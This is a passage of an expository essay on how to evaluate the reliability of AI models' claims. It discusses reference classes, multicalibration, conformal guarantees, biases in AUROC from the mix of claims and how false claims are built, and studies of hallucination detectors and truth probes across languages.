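| 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% |

E's figures assume that the user drops answers at random, since E's confidence gives no basis for choosing which ones to drop. F is better for users willing to discard at least 12% of its answers, while E is better for those who must use them all. A single score would hide this difference. F also moves ahead of E when the penalty for wrong answers rises from 1 to 3, because F can then withhold the answers it gets wrong.

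Cacioli found a similar reversal between real models on trivia questions. He ranked each model's answers by the average log-probability the model assigned to their words and word fragments, and kept the top half.

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the top half | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
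| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

Gemma-2 was the most accurate overall, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct overtook it once both discarded half their answers. The four models in the study ranked in the same order by accuracy gain as by his measure of how informative their confidence was. Four models is a small sample, though, and the gains depend partly on accuracy, although he suggests they are mostly independent of it. Gemma-2 could have gained at most 37.3 points, whereas the less accurate Llama-3-8B-Base could have gained 47.8. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved the largest share of its possible gain, at 59%, followed by the base model at 55% and Gemma-2 at 47%.

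Rabanser and colleagues found that discarding agents' low-confidence answers on GAIA brought modest gains for most models and larger ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, for most models, this looked no different from discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

The curves depend only on the order of the answers, so a badly calibrated system can have excellent curves. F's curve shows that keeping 80% of its answers gives perfect accuracy, but a tester had to mark the answers before drawing it. A user who has no such curve and wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right has to rely on the stated probabilities, so these need to be calibrated.

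## Which class of claims should count

A system's stated probabilities can be calibrated over a whole collection of answers but not over a smaller collection inside it. Discrimination also depends on the class, because the tester has to choose which true and false claims to compare. Per-item accuracy depends on it too, even though the tester marks each answer separately. People usually want to know about answers that nobody has marked yet, and for that they rely on an average over the questions the tester chose. The tester also chooses how to weight those questions, even when the weights are equal.

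Even a single claim is a small class, because people can word it in many ways. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that changed the format of prompts but not their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points.

Suppose someone asks a system, in Portuguese, whether a drug approved last year makes a common antibiotic less effective, and the system says it does. The claim belongs to at least four classes. The figures below are invented.

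| Class | Claims tested | Share judged correctly | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5,000 | 91% | 70 points |
| Drug interactions | 400 | 78% | 50 points |
| Findings from the past year | 300 | 62% | 20 points |
| Questions in Portuguese | 2,000 | 88% | 76 points |

Accuracy and discrimination both change with the class, and one is higher for medicine while the other is higher for questions in Portuguese. Only four of the tested claims belong to all four classes, too few to give a useful separate score.

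### The reference class problem

John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach named it the reference class problem in 1949. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, give a formal version adapted from Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. The argument has four steps:

1. A single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome is more common in some than in others.
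2. Data can show how common the outcome is in a large enough class, but not how probable it is in a single case.
3. Two of these classes may overlap without either containing the other, so a rule of preferring the smaller class inside the larger one doesn't choose between them.
4. The data therefore don't give the single case a unique probability.

In the example, drug interactions are part of medicine, so the 78% for drug interactions seems more relevant than the 91% for medicine. But recent findings and drug interactions overlap without either containing the other, and the table doesn't show whether to prefer 62% or 78%. Hájek argues that the problem of choosing a class isn't confined to people who define probability as frequency.

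Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the probability that he failed to pay could be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is counted as one of the crowd, the scouts or the Canadians. In fact, Alfred must have paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians add up to 10 people only if he is counted in both groups. The puzzle would work as intended if 11 people had paid. A tester can make the same kind of check, since combining data from several classes sometimes reveals more than choosing one.

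### The generality problem

Reliabilism, Goldman's later account of justification, has a similar problem because it judges a belief by the reliability of the process behind it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue as follows:

1. The particular events that led to a belief happen only once, so only a *type* of process can be reliable.
2. Every particular process belongs to countless types, some much more reliable than others.
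3. Reliabilism therefore has no verdict on any belief until reliabilists specify which type counts.

Their example is Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable still. She is also identifying a tree's species from behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is window glass. When the system answers the question about the antibiotic, it is likewise answering a medical question, answering in Portuguese and saying "yes" to a claim.

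Conee and Feldman say a solution must follow a general principle, classify beliefs plausibly, and not covertly rely on some other standard of justification. They compare choosing types case by case to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then using a list of winners to decide what is suitable. A tester who chooses the class of claims after seeing the scores is doing much the same.

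They reject everyday categories as too numerous and too broad. A hasty glance, for example, can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden but not believing that it has a particular number of leaves. Scientific categories don't pick out a single type either, because the same act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

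Other philosophers have offered solutions. *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism* (2005) says a solution must avoid types so narrow that each occurs only once and types so broad that they mix beliefs with different standing. The classes used to test AI can also be too narrow or too broad. A class containing only the antibiotic claim would give an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, while a class of all claims would combine claims about drug interactions with claims about capital cities.

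Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs an answer to the generality problem. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Testers can't avoid the problem either way, because a score has to be a rate over some class of claims.

### Choosing the narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach proposed using the most specific class with reliable data. For the antibiotic claim, that rules out using only the four claims that belong to every class. If the system judged three of those four correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 19% to 99%. For the 400 drug-interaction claims, the interval is 78% plus or minus about four points.

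The rule still leaves a choice between drug interactions and recent findings, both of which have enough data. It also doesn't determine when to stop dividing classes. Roth and Tolbert discuss a stricter standard from Salmon, who wanted a class in which no further division would change the rate. They point out that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data, because the standard covers every possible division.

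### Letting the user's purpose decide

Zhao chooses the class of claims according to how people will use the system. He borrows the idea of an *operational profile* from software engineering, which is a list of the requests and conditions a program will meet, with the probability of each. Two people can run the same program and experience different failure rates because one more often makes requests it handles badly.

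His argument for weighting by use draws on Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A test of rare, difficult questions can therefore be good at finding faults and still give a poor estimate of how often a user will meet one. A tester can correct for this by giving overrepresented questions less weight, but weighting can't correct for kinds of question that the test left out.

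*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which Zhao builds on, uses separate profiles for general use and for particular subjects. Zhao reports that in that paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so the model's estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of questions.

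A user's purpose can determine which claims to include and which errors are serious, but not which features of a claim make an error more likely. The person asking about the antibiotic wants to avoid a harmful combination of drugs, which is a reason to choose drug interactions as the class rather than medicine in general. Whether the system is worse on recently approved drugs is a fact about the system, and it matters whatever the user's purpose. Purposes are also hard to identify for a public chatbot with millions of users. Zhao presents his approach as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

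### Grouping answers by the process behind them

A tester could instead group answers by how the system produced them. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) suggests a similar approach for people, where the relevant type depends on how someone forms their degree of confidence. For AI, this would separate confidence a model states in words from confidence calculated from its word probabilities.

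Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, groups systems in more detail. He argues that a model whose words refer to the world may still be unable to detect and repair its errors. He therefore describes a system by the "live routes" through which a new fact can correct its output, such as a search tool, a program that runs code or a human reviewer. A model that answers from memory has only the corrections that people made to its training text. If researchers discovered the antibiotic interaction after the model's training ended, that discovery can't correct its answer.

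Reynolds lists five conditions for a system to be able to correct itself:

- Information about the fact in question reaches the system.
- The system can notice a mismatch with its answer.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the original mistake.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- The response improves the answer in time.

He illustrates the last condition with a thermometer connected to an independent monitor. If the monitor correctly reports that the thermometer is drifting but everyone ignores the alert, nothing gets corrected.

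To test whether a check is independent, Reynolds proposes measuring how often it repeats the system's errors and how often it spoils right answers. Suppose 20% of a system's draft answers are wrong, and the check never spoils a right one. If the check is a second copy of the same model that repeats 90% of the errors and corrects the rest, 18% of the final answers will be wrong. If it is a comparison against a drug database that repeats 30% of the errors and corrects the rest, 6% will be wrong. These two systems belong in different classes even though they use the same model and answer the same questions.

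Reynolds's scheme also makes falsifiable predictions, which are proposals for tests rather than results. Search should help with recent facts that someone has recorded, but not with facts that would require a new experiment. Image input should help more with recognising objects than with precise measurement. If each addition improved every kind of task equally, that would count against the scheme. The scheme should also predict results on new combinations of checks and tasks better than a model based only on the information each system receives.

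Reynolds's scheme comes closer than everyday categories to meeting Conee and Feldman's conditions, because it keeps a group only if the group predicts errors. But "has a search tool" covers both a current database and one that is years out of date. Reynolds counts a route only if the relevant information gets through it. If a tester decided whether it had after seeing the answers, "working search" could come to mean "search that led to a right answer", and the class would be reliable by definition. Reynolds reduces this risk by requiring the tester to declare the target and the criterion for improvement in advance. Even so, his predictions differ by task, so a class based on process must also specify a subject.

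### Reporting several classes

The remaining answer is that no class counts more than the others. Roth and Tolbert accept this for single cases, where they think statistics can't resolve the problem. A tester who agreed could publish a score for every class and let the reader choose. That would be honest, but someone deciding whether to take two drugs together still has to act on one answer. The number of classes also grows quickly, since 20 yes-or-no features define more than a million combinations.

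These answers can be combined. The purpose can determine which claims belong in the class and how to weight them, and a description of the process can specify which system is being tested. The tester can then look within the class for narrower groups of claims on which the system does much worse.

### Calibration in many groups at once

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes the need to choose a single class. It requires probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. For example, if a system gives some claims about drug interactions an 80% probability of being true, about 80% of them should be true, and the same should hold for claims about recent findings and for answers to questions in Portuguese.

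One method starts with a system's existing probabilities and repeatedly looks for the group and probability level that contribute most to the error. Suppose the system gives an 80% probability to 200 claims in Portuguese and only 62% of them are true. The method changes the probability for those claims to 62%, which lowers their Brier score by 0.18², or about 0.03. It then checks all the groups again, because some of those claims also belong to other groups.

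Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is less serious for people who make many predictions. Suppose one model gives each of 200 claims a 90% probability and another gives each 60%. A tester can treat those 200 claims as a new class and count how many are true. If 130 are, the rate is 65%, and the model that gave 90% needs correcting. Two models therefore can't remain equally well supported while disagreeing widely about a large share of cases. This test can't settle a disagreement about one claim, because a single outcome is compatible with both 60% and 90%.

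Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models' false answers, grouping them by topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that a predictor calibrated by topic can still be miscalibrated for groups of answers within a topic. They looked at answers about computer security that such a predictor had rated 70% to 80% likely to be right. The average rating was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when its written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest.

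Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used another language model to assign the labels. On four sets of questions answered by Qwen3-8B, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Reasoning groups also improved calibration across topics when the method had no topic information. This is some evidence for grouping claims by the process that produced them, although it comes from one fairly small model.

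The guarantee is weakest for small groups. In the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use, the average squared calibration error within a group can be as large as

α ÷ (share of all cases that belong to the group),

where α is the tolerance the tester chooses. With α at 0.001, the limit for the whole collection corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points. For a group with 1% of the cases, the limit is 0.1, which corresponds to about 32 points. So the narrow classes that seem most relevant to a single claim get the least protection.

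The tester also has to list the groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) relaxes this requirement for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Its method limits the bias in any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from a numerical representation of each comparison. Naming known groups can further reduce errors in those groups. Languages are obvious groups to name because *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of more than 100 languages, suggests that English-dominated training makes the usual confidence scores less suitable for other languages.

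### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. As *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explain, Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 method splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those that score below the threshold. To choose the threshold for a 95% guarantee, a tester could take 99 answers whose claims people have checked. For each answer, the tester finds the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. The tester then sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 95th.

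If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the threshold its answer needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 95% chance of being high enough that every claim left in the answer is true. This guarantee applies to the answer as a whole, and a method could meet it by removing every claim, so researchers also measure how many claims remain.

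The 95% is an average over all questions from the same source. If four-fifths of the questions are easy and the guarantee holds for 99% of them, it can hold for as few as 79% of the hard ones and still average 95% (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 79 = 95). The antibiotic question could easily be one of the hard ones.

Real results can look almost exactly like this. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) studied a related guarantee, in which the system returns a set of candidate answers and at least one should be right. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. With a single threshold, the set contained a right answer for 95.1% of problems overall but only 79.9% in the worst of five equal-sized difficulty groups. The other four groups must have averaged about 99%. The sets contained 4.7 of the five candidates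 on average, so the user would still have had to find the right one.

Ye and colleagues' method adjusts the threshold to the estimated difficulty of each problem. It raised the figure for the worst group to 88.5% and reduced the average set size to 2.4 candidates. But a much simpler rule that always returned one candidate reached 86.5% in the worst group and 96.4% overall, so the advantage on these problems was small. On trivia questions with a target of 80%, the single threshold reached 65.1% in the worse of two groups. One version of the new method raised this to 76.3%, and another only to 65.4%.

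Ye and colleagues note that no method can provide an exact guarantee for every individual question from finite data without further assumptions. Their method therefore depends on which features are chosen to describe the questions. The method by Cherian and colleagues (2024), which *Conformal Policy Control* also describes, extends the guarantee to chosen subgroups. With either method, someone still has to decide which differences between questions matter.

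### What a class definition must state

A score is hard to interpret unless the tester says what the class contains and how it came about. The example below is invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Claims that one prescription drug changes the effect of another, put in Portuguese to a named version of the system with web search on |
| How the tester sampled the claims | 300 true claims chosen at random from the interactions that hospital pharmacists looked up in 2025 |
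| How the tester made the false claims | 300 claims in which a related drug that trials have shown not to interact replaces one of the two drugs |
| Share true | 50% in the test, and an estimated 80% in the pharmacists' work |
| Date | Pharmacists confirmed the truth of each claim, and the tester ran the system, in September 2026 |
| What the tester fixed in advance | The scope, subgroups, exclusions and marking rules, published in August 2026 |

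The scope should name the system's version and tools because a change to either can make the result outdated. Zhao also recommends recording a review date and the changes that would require a new test. The source of the false claims matters because a random drug name would be much easier to reject than a related drug. The date of the claims matters too, since a later trial could lead doctors to accept a claim previously considered false.

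Fixing the class in advance prevents the tester from choosing a flattering one after seeing the results. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on every subject, and a tester tries it on ten subjects with 100 claims each. By chance alone, its measured accuracy on its best subject will probably be about 86%. If the tester published only that subject, the score would be too high even if every claim had been graded correctly.

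## How the mix of claims changes the score

Even when a tester fixes the class in advance, the score can mislead if some groups of claims in the class are true more often than others. Suppose a class covers two topics, with 100 claims on each. On the first topic, 90 claims are true, and the system scores every claim 0.8. On the second, 10 are true, and it scores every claim 0.3.

Within each topic, all the scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.50. Pooling the topics gives 100 true claims and 100 false ones, which make 10,000 true-false pairs.

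| Pair | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| True claim from the mostly true topic, false claim from the mostly false topic | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | True claim |
| Both claims from the same topic | 900 + 900 = 1,800 | Tie |
| True claim from the mostly false topic, false claim from the mostly true topic | 10 × 10 = 100 | False claim |

Each tied pair counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) ÷ 10,000 = 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 80 percentage points, compared with 60 for System B. But the system's scores separate only the two topics, not the true and false claims within either topic.

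These scores could still help someone who asks about both topics and doesn't know that one contains far more falsehoods, but they are useless to someone who asks about only one topic. The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of true and false claims the tester chose for each topic. If half the claims in each topic had been true, the pooled AUROC would have been 0.50 with the same scores.

Researchers often choose AUROC because it doesn't depend on the balance between true and false claims. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives this as one reason for using it to compare hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model's answer is false. This holds as long as the proportions of different kinds of claims stay the same within the true claims and within the false claims. In the example, a tester could add 100 more false claims, again with 10 from one topic and 90 from the other,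 and AUROC would still be 0.90. If all 100 came from one topic, AUROC would change.

Hallucination detectors can use the same shortcut. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that can answer few history questions but can answer those about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that relies on the subject of the question will predict that the model can't answer those about Lincoln either.

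A tester can remove this shortcut by comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports this within-question AUROC for three detectors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the score of one detector, HARP, dropped noticeably more than the other two, which suggests that more of its pooled score came from differences between questions. On another set, the pooled and within-question scores were much closer for all three. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score always gets a within-question AUROC of 0.50, however high its pooled score is.

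### How testers make false claims

Testers can take true claims from an encyclopedia or a database, but they have to make or collect the false ones. Each common method of doing so can leave clues unrelated to truth.

| Method | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Negate a true claim | "Canberra is not the capital of Australia." | If only false claims contain "not", the system can reject them by spotting that word. |
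| Swap a name | "Canberra is the capital of Peru." | A random name is often absurd, and some swaps produce another true claim. |
| Use a plausible rival answer | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | If software writes the rival answers, their style may differ from that of the true ones. |
| Collect circulating rumours | A false story that is spreading online | Rumours may differ from true claims in topic and tone. |

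Some testers avoid absurd falsehoods. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made false equations by raising or lowering the right answer by 1 to 10, so that the errors would not be obvious.

Obvious falsehoods raise a discrimination score because they are easy to reject. Suppose a system accepts 80% of true claims, 50% of plausible falsehoods and 5% of absurd ones. Its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is 30 percentage points if all the false claims are plausible and 75 if they are all absurd.

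AUROC behaves in the same way. If the false claims are of two kinds, and the tester compares both with the same true claims, then

overall AUROC = *w* × AUROC for one kind + (1 − *w*) × AUROC for the other,

where *w* is the share of false claims that belong to the first kind. A system with an AUROC of 0.95 on absurd falsehoods and 0.60 on plausible ones would score 0.88 if 80% of the falsehoods were absurd, and 0.67 if 20% were. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) derives this result for two kinds of wrong answer by language models. The proportions of the two kinds varied substantially between models, so a detector's overall AUROC can change from one model to another even if it handles each kind equally well.

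Experiments support the idea that worse errors are easier to detect. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) graded factual errors into three levels of severity, and every detector it tested did better on more severe errors. Two reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics. The best detector differed between subjects, so the choice of subjects can also change how detectors rank.

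Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested whether the wording of answers could identify the false ones. In HaluEval, a popular set of questions, ChatGPT wrote the false answers. A simple comparison of wording, with no access to the model's internal activity, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 500 HaluEval examples. Their own detector, DRIFT, which reads internal activity, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

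The size of this drop is uncertain. DRIFT scores 0.96 on HaluEval in the paper's main results, but 0.64 in its table of transfer between datasets when both trained and tested on HaluEval. The wording comparison is also hard to interpret, because the published formula produces one number for each pair of right and wrong answers, and that number can't by itself rank one answer above the other.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

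Medical researchers face a similar problem called *spectrum bias*, which arises when they evaluate a diagnostic test on patients who are easier to classify than those doctors will use it on. The figures below are for a hypothetical blood test for bowel cancer.

| Who takes the test | Share with a positive result |
|---|---|
| People with advanced cancer | 95% |
| People with early cancer | 50% |
| People with other bowel diseases | 20% |
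| Healthy volunteers | 2% |

In a study that compared patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers, the blood test would have a gap of 93 percentage points between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The same test would have a gap of 30 points in a clinic where the patients have either early cancer or another bowel disease.

If a system's job is to detect false claims, absurd falsehoods are like advanced cancer and plausible ones are like early cancer. Famous truths, such as Paris being the capital of France, are like healthy volunteers. True claims that sound wrong, such as that Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun, are like the patients with other bowel diseases. A tester who adds plausible falsehoods but keeps only famous truths has therefore fixed only half of the problem.

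### Tests with only false claims

Some tests contain no true claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on ten false claims from the company's catalogue of falsehoods spreading online. Testers put each claim to the chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request intended to produce misinformation. Analysts then mark each of the 30 replies as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

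A system that labeled every claim misinformation would get 30 debunks out of 30 and rank above System B, which accepts 20% of false claims and so would repeat two of the ten on average. A chatbot that declined every request would also repeat no misinformation, but its replies would count as non-responses.

The monitor addresses a real concern by measuring how readily chatbots repeat known falsehoods, which is close to the false-alarm rate in signal detection. To find out whether the chatbots can tell true news from false, NewsGuard would also need to test them with true reports, preferably surprising ones, in the same three styles.

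Ten claims are also a very small sample. Replies to three prompts about the same claim will often be right or wrong together, so 30 prompts give less evidence than 30 separate claims would. If a chatbot repeated three of the ten claims in every style, a 95% confidence interval for how often it repeats similar claims would run from about 7% to 65%.

### Questions that earlier models failed

A test can't distinguish between good models if they all answer nearly every question correctly. Testers therefore often drop easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience, or replace them with questions that existing models get wrong.

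Selecting questions in this way can also give different scores to models that are equally good. Suppose models G and H each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the tester keeps only the 300 that G got wrong. If G gives the same answers again, its accuracy is 0%. If H also got 240 of those 300 wrong, its accuracy is 20%. If H's errors are unrelated to G's, its accuracy is about 70%. The new score depends on how much a model's errors differ from G's as well as on how much the model knows.

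Some of the 300 questions may not be hard. In the extreme case, G has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly each time the tester asks it. The 300 failures would then be bad luck, and G would get about 70% of them right on a second attempt.

Selection also increases the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If 20 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, the tester will mark G wrong on nearly all of those questions, however good its answers are. These questions would then make up nearly 7% of the selected set, compared with 2% of the original.

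A selected set is still useful for finding weaknesses and tracking progress on them. But H's 20% score doesn't estimate how often H will answer a user correctly, because the tester left out the questions that G could answer.

### The same claims in different languages

A model may seem worse in one language because the claims in that language are harder. *Fair Fact-Checking* avoids this by testing the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. It uses AUROC because some models lean towards one verdict.

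Llama-3B, a small open model, had an AUROC of 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Across eight open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), AUROC averaged 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages.

Two of the smallest models, Llama-3B and Mistral-7B, account for about two-thirds of that average. Their gaps were 0.116 and 0.130, while the other six models averaged about 0.02. But size doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek-67B scored 0.875 in English and 0.642 in Arabic.

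A model that gives poor verdicts may still have the relevant information. A probe of Llama-3B's internal activity separated true from false claims in Arabic with an AUROC of 0.871, even though the model's own verdicts were close to chance.

A low score can also come from a fault in the test. DeepSeek-67B at first scored 0.501 in Chinese because the software that converts text into units for the model had deleted all the Chinese characters, leaving the same empty prompt every time. After the researchers fixed the fault, the model scored 0.855.

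The 18 sentence templates listed in *Fair Fact-Checking* account for all 1,500 of its claims, and none is about news, although the abstract describes a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Claims about twin cities, shared borders and official languages make up 73% of the set. A typical false claim is "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria." The researchers acknowledge that the templates produce ungrammatical Polish, so awkward wording may explain part of the gap in some languages.

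Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) ran a Type 2 comparison in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*). Four open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters answered questions, and detectors predicted which answers were wrong. Moving from English to languages with less training data usually reduced the models' accuracy much more than the detectors' AUROC.

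The contrast is weaker after allowing for chance, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50 but almost no right answers to open questions. The figures below are averages over the four models for a detector that reads internal activity. The researchers trained the detector separately in each language. The accuracy and AUROC figures for languages other than English are approximate, because the paper reports them as percentage changes.

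| | English | Other language | Share of the margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions about capitals, Urdu | 77% | 26% | 66% |
| Detector's AUROC on the same questions | 0.79 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Accuracy on science and mathematics questions with four options, Bengali | 61% | 42% | 53% |
| Detector's AUROC on the same questions | 0.80 | 0.66 | 48% |

The detector held up better than the models on the questions about capitals, but on the multiple-choice questions both lost about half their margin over chance.

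Translation and marking errors may have affected both measures. In manual checks, about 90% of the translated questions about capitals and similar facts were correct. Automatic marking of the models' answers was right more than 95% of the time in English, but a little over 88% in the other languages.

The detectors' performance also depended on the language of their training data. A version that read a different part of the models' activity had an AUROC on Urdu questions about capitals of 0.70 after training in Urdu, 0.67 after training in all five languages, and about 0.52 after training only in English. The English-trained detector had an AUROC of 0.80 in English, so testing it only in English would not have shown that it was close to chance in Urdu.

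### Truth classifiers on negated claims and new topics

Some researchers hope to find a general signal of truth inside language models. They record a model's internal activity at one of its processing layers for many true and false statements, then train a classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier detects truth itself, it should also work on statements unlike those in its training data.

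Early classifiers often failed on negated claims. Poulis and colleagues credit an explanation to Bürger and co-authors (2024), who found two patterns in a model's activity. One tracks truth in general, and the other tracks truth in positive statements but reverses when the statement contains "not". A classifier trained only on positive statements could learn either pattern.

Poulis and colleagues tested this at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained classifiers on claims such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on claims such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 onward, the classifiers were almost perfect on positive claims. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated claims was close to 0, so the classifiers scored nearly every false claim above nearly every true one.

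A classifier that only checked whether the city and country belonged together would behave exactly this way. If half the positive claims and half the negated claims were true, its AUROC on a mixed test would equal the share of positive claims. It would score 0.90 on a test with 90% positive claims and 0.50 on an even mixture.

In the middle layers, the classifiers also worked well on negated claims. Poulis and colleagues argue that Bürger and co-authors studied a transitional layer, where the two patterns were about equally strong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested classifiers on negated claims in six topics, using Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that classifiers transferred well to simple logical changes such as negation but less well to harder sets of questions.

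A classifier can do better on a new topic than on a harder version of the task it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues found that a classifier trained on simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on claims about where cities are. But classifiers trained on one-step equations did much worse on equations with two or three steps, and one trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

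Counting caused similar problems. A classifier trained on claims about how many of two cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A classifier trained on five-city claims scored 0.82, so the model's activity contained a usable signal that the first classifier had missed. The harder statements were also longer, so length may also have contributed to the failures. All four models in the study had between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

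The format of the text also affects the score. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that classifiers trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, found similar variation in a broader comparison of 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code and mathematics. A detector's performance depended on both the task and the model. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best scores but didn't guarantee consistent gains. The comparison used open Llama and Qwen models because detectors that use internal activity need access that companies rarely give outsiders to their leading commercial models.

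## Whether accuracy and discrimination agree on real models

Accuracy and discrimination can rank the invented Systems A and B in opposite orders. On real models, the two measures agree in some studies and disagree in others. Most of the evidence concerns Type 2 discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Four open models

The most detailed comparison is Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, in the version he corrected in July 2026. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which makes 224,000 answers. He measured confidence by the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its answer. On the 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1, the results were:

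| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 |

The most accurate of the four models discriminated worst, the least accurate discriminated best, and the middle two came in the same order on both measures, giving a rank correlation of −0.80. With four models, a correlation at least this negative would occur by chance one time in six. On the other 3,000 questions, which come from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, the correlation was 0. The results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to discrimination, but not that more accurate models are generally worse at it.

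Cacioli also compared subjects within TriviaQA, using his measure of how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. This measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

| Subject | Gemma-2 | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 8% | 14% | 15% | 26% |
| Geography | 8% | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| History and politics | 14% | 24% | 19% | 30% |
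| Sports | 13% | 35% | 21% | 27% |
| Arts and literature | 19% | 31% | 21% | 32% |
| Pop culture | 28% | 35% | 30% | 33% |

Gemma-2 came last in every subject, so its low overall score doesn't come from one weak area. All four models did worst on science and technology. The subject mattered as much as the model, since Gemma-2's confidence was more informative on pop culture than Llama-3-Base's was on science.

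Llama-3-Base's good discrimination did not make up for its low accuracy. In the accuracy-coverage results described earlier, it was still less accurate than Gemma-2 with half of each model's answers discarded. Llama-3-Instruct, which came second on both accuracy and AUROC, was more accurate than either. Someone who planned to discard half the answers would therefore have chosen the wrong model by looking at either accuracy or AUROC alone.

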